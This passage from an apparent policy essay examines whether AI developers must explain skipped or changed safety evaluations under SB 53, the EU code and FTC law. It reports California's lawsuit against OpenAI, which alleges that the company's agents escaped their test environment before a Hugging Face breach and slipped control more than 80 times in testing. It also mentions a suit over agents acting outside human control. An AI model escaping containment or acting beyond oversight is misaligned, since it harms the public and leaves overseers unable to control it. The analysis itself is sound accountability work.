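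OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, in which case its reports probably lacked results that the act requires. It may have decided that a loss-of-control tier wasn't practicable for these models, which the framework seems to allow. Or it may have kept using its older system, which would be hard to reconcile with a framework it is legally bound to follow. OpenAI could have cleared up most of this uncertainty with one sentence in the Astra card, for instance that its tests couldn't yet distinguish Tier 1 from Tier 2, but neither its framework nor SB 53 clearly required it to do so.

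### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither its title page nor its introduction mentions SB 53 or risk tiers, so the lawsuit is not evidence that the state agrees with the Midas Project.

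The lawsuit still matters for missed evaluations because part of it concerns statements about testing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. He also alleges that it failed to follow its internal policies. If a court accepts that a company can break the law by failing to keep such assurances, the same reasoning could apply to a developer that claims to test every model before release and doesn't.

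OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported them.

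The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 400 times that, but California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person misled, which would make the total much larger for a product with millions of users.

The complaint also suggests that explanations can be hard to get. OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even if he is exaggerating, an official with subpoena power needed months and a lawsuit to pursue details that a journalist or customer has no right to demand.

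### When silence is deceptive

American consumer protection law is older and broader than any AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer that advertises an outside test as completed when none took place would clearly risk an FTC deception claim.

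Silence is harder to challenge. In 1984, the FTC found that International Harvester, a tractor maker, had acted unfairly but not deceptively when it failed to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray out when they loosened the fuel cap. The commission found the failure unfair because people had been badly hurt. It distinguished a pure omission from a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what the company leaves out.

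A developer that has never mentioned a biological test and doesn't run one is much like a company that makes a pure omission. A developer that announces the test, skips it, and then publishes a reassuring system card is closer to telling a half-truth, because customers may assume that the reassurance is based partly on that test. Announcing a test can therefore create a legal reason to disclose that it was skipped. But the FTC would still have to show that the missing test mattered to customers, which may be difficult if the danger was mainly to other people. Briefly disclosing that the test didn't happen would also normally correct the false impression, so this law gives a developer little reason to explain why.

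In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC generally keeps its inquiries confidential until it brings a case or closes the matter, so it isn't yet clear whether this one covers missed evaluations.

Private groups are trying a similar approach. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (12 November 2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which would rule out most people whose only grievance is that they trusted an announcement. The law protects customers' expectations better than those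 of people who would be harmed by a dangerous model but never paid for it.

### Changed policies and missed tests

Developers have a much clearer duty to explain themselves when they change a policy. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's act requires the same. The EU code requires developers to keep a changelog of how and why a framework changed and to send the AI Office the new version within five business days, though the public may see only a summary.

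None of these rules applies if a company ignores part of its policy without changing it. Suppose one developer removes a laboratory study of biological risk from its framework, while another keeps the study but skips it for its next model. The first has 30 days to justify the change to the public. The second may have to pay a penalty if the state finds out, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish its reasons for skipping the study.

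Lawmakers may have had a sensible reason for treating policy changes differently from skipped tests. A company is allowed to change its policy, and the change affects every later model, so the public can ask only for an explanation. Skipping a test affects one model and already counts as a violation, though it can be penalized only if somebody notices it.

It is sometimes unclear whether a company has changed its safety policy or failed to follow it. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with its level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It admitted to Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified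 its intention in the safety report released with the model. If a company can decide what its policy means in a model's safety report, it may never have to call the new reading a change or justify it as one.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same imbalance as the laws it was written to satisfy. OpenAI promises to justify material changes publicly. But if its yearly review finds that it has failed to follow the EU code, it promises only to make and carry out a plan to correct the problem. It does not promise to publish the plan, the failure or the reason for the failure.
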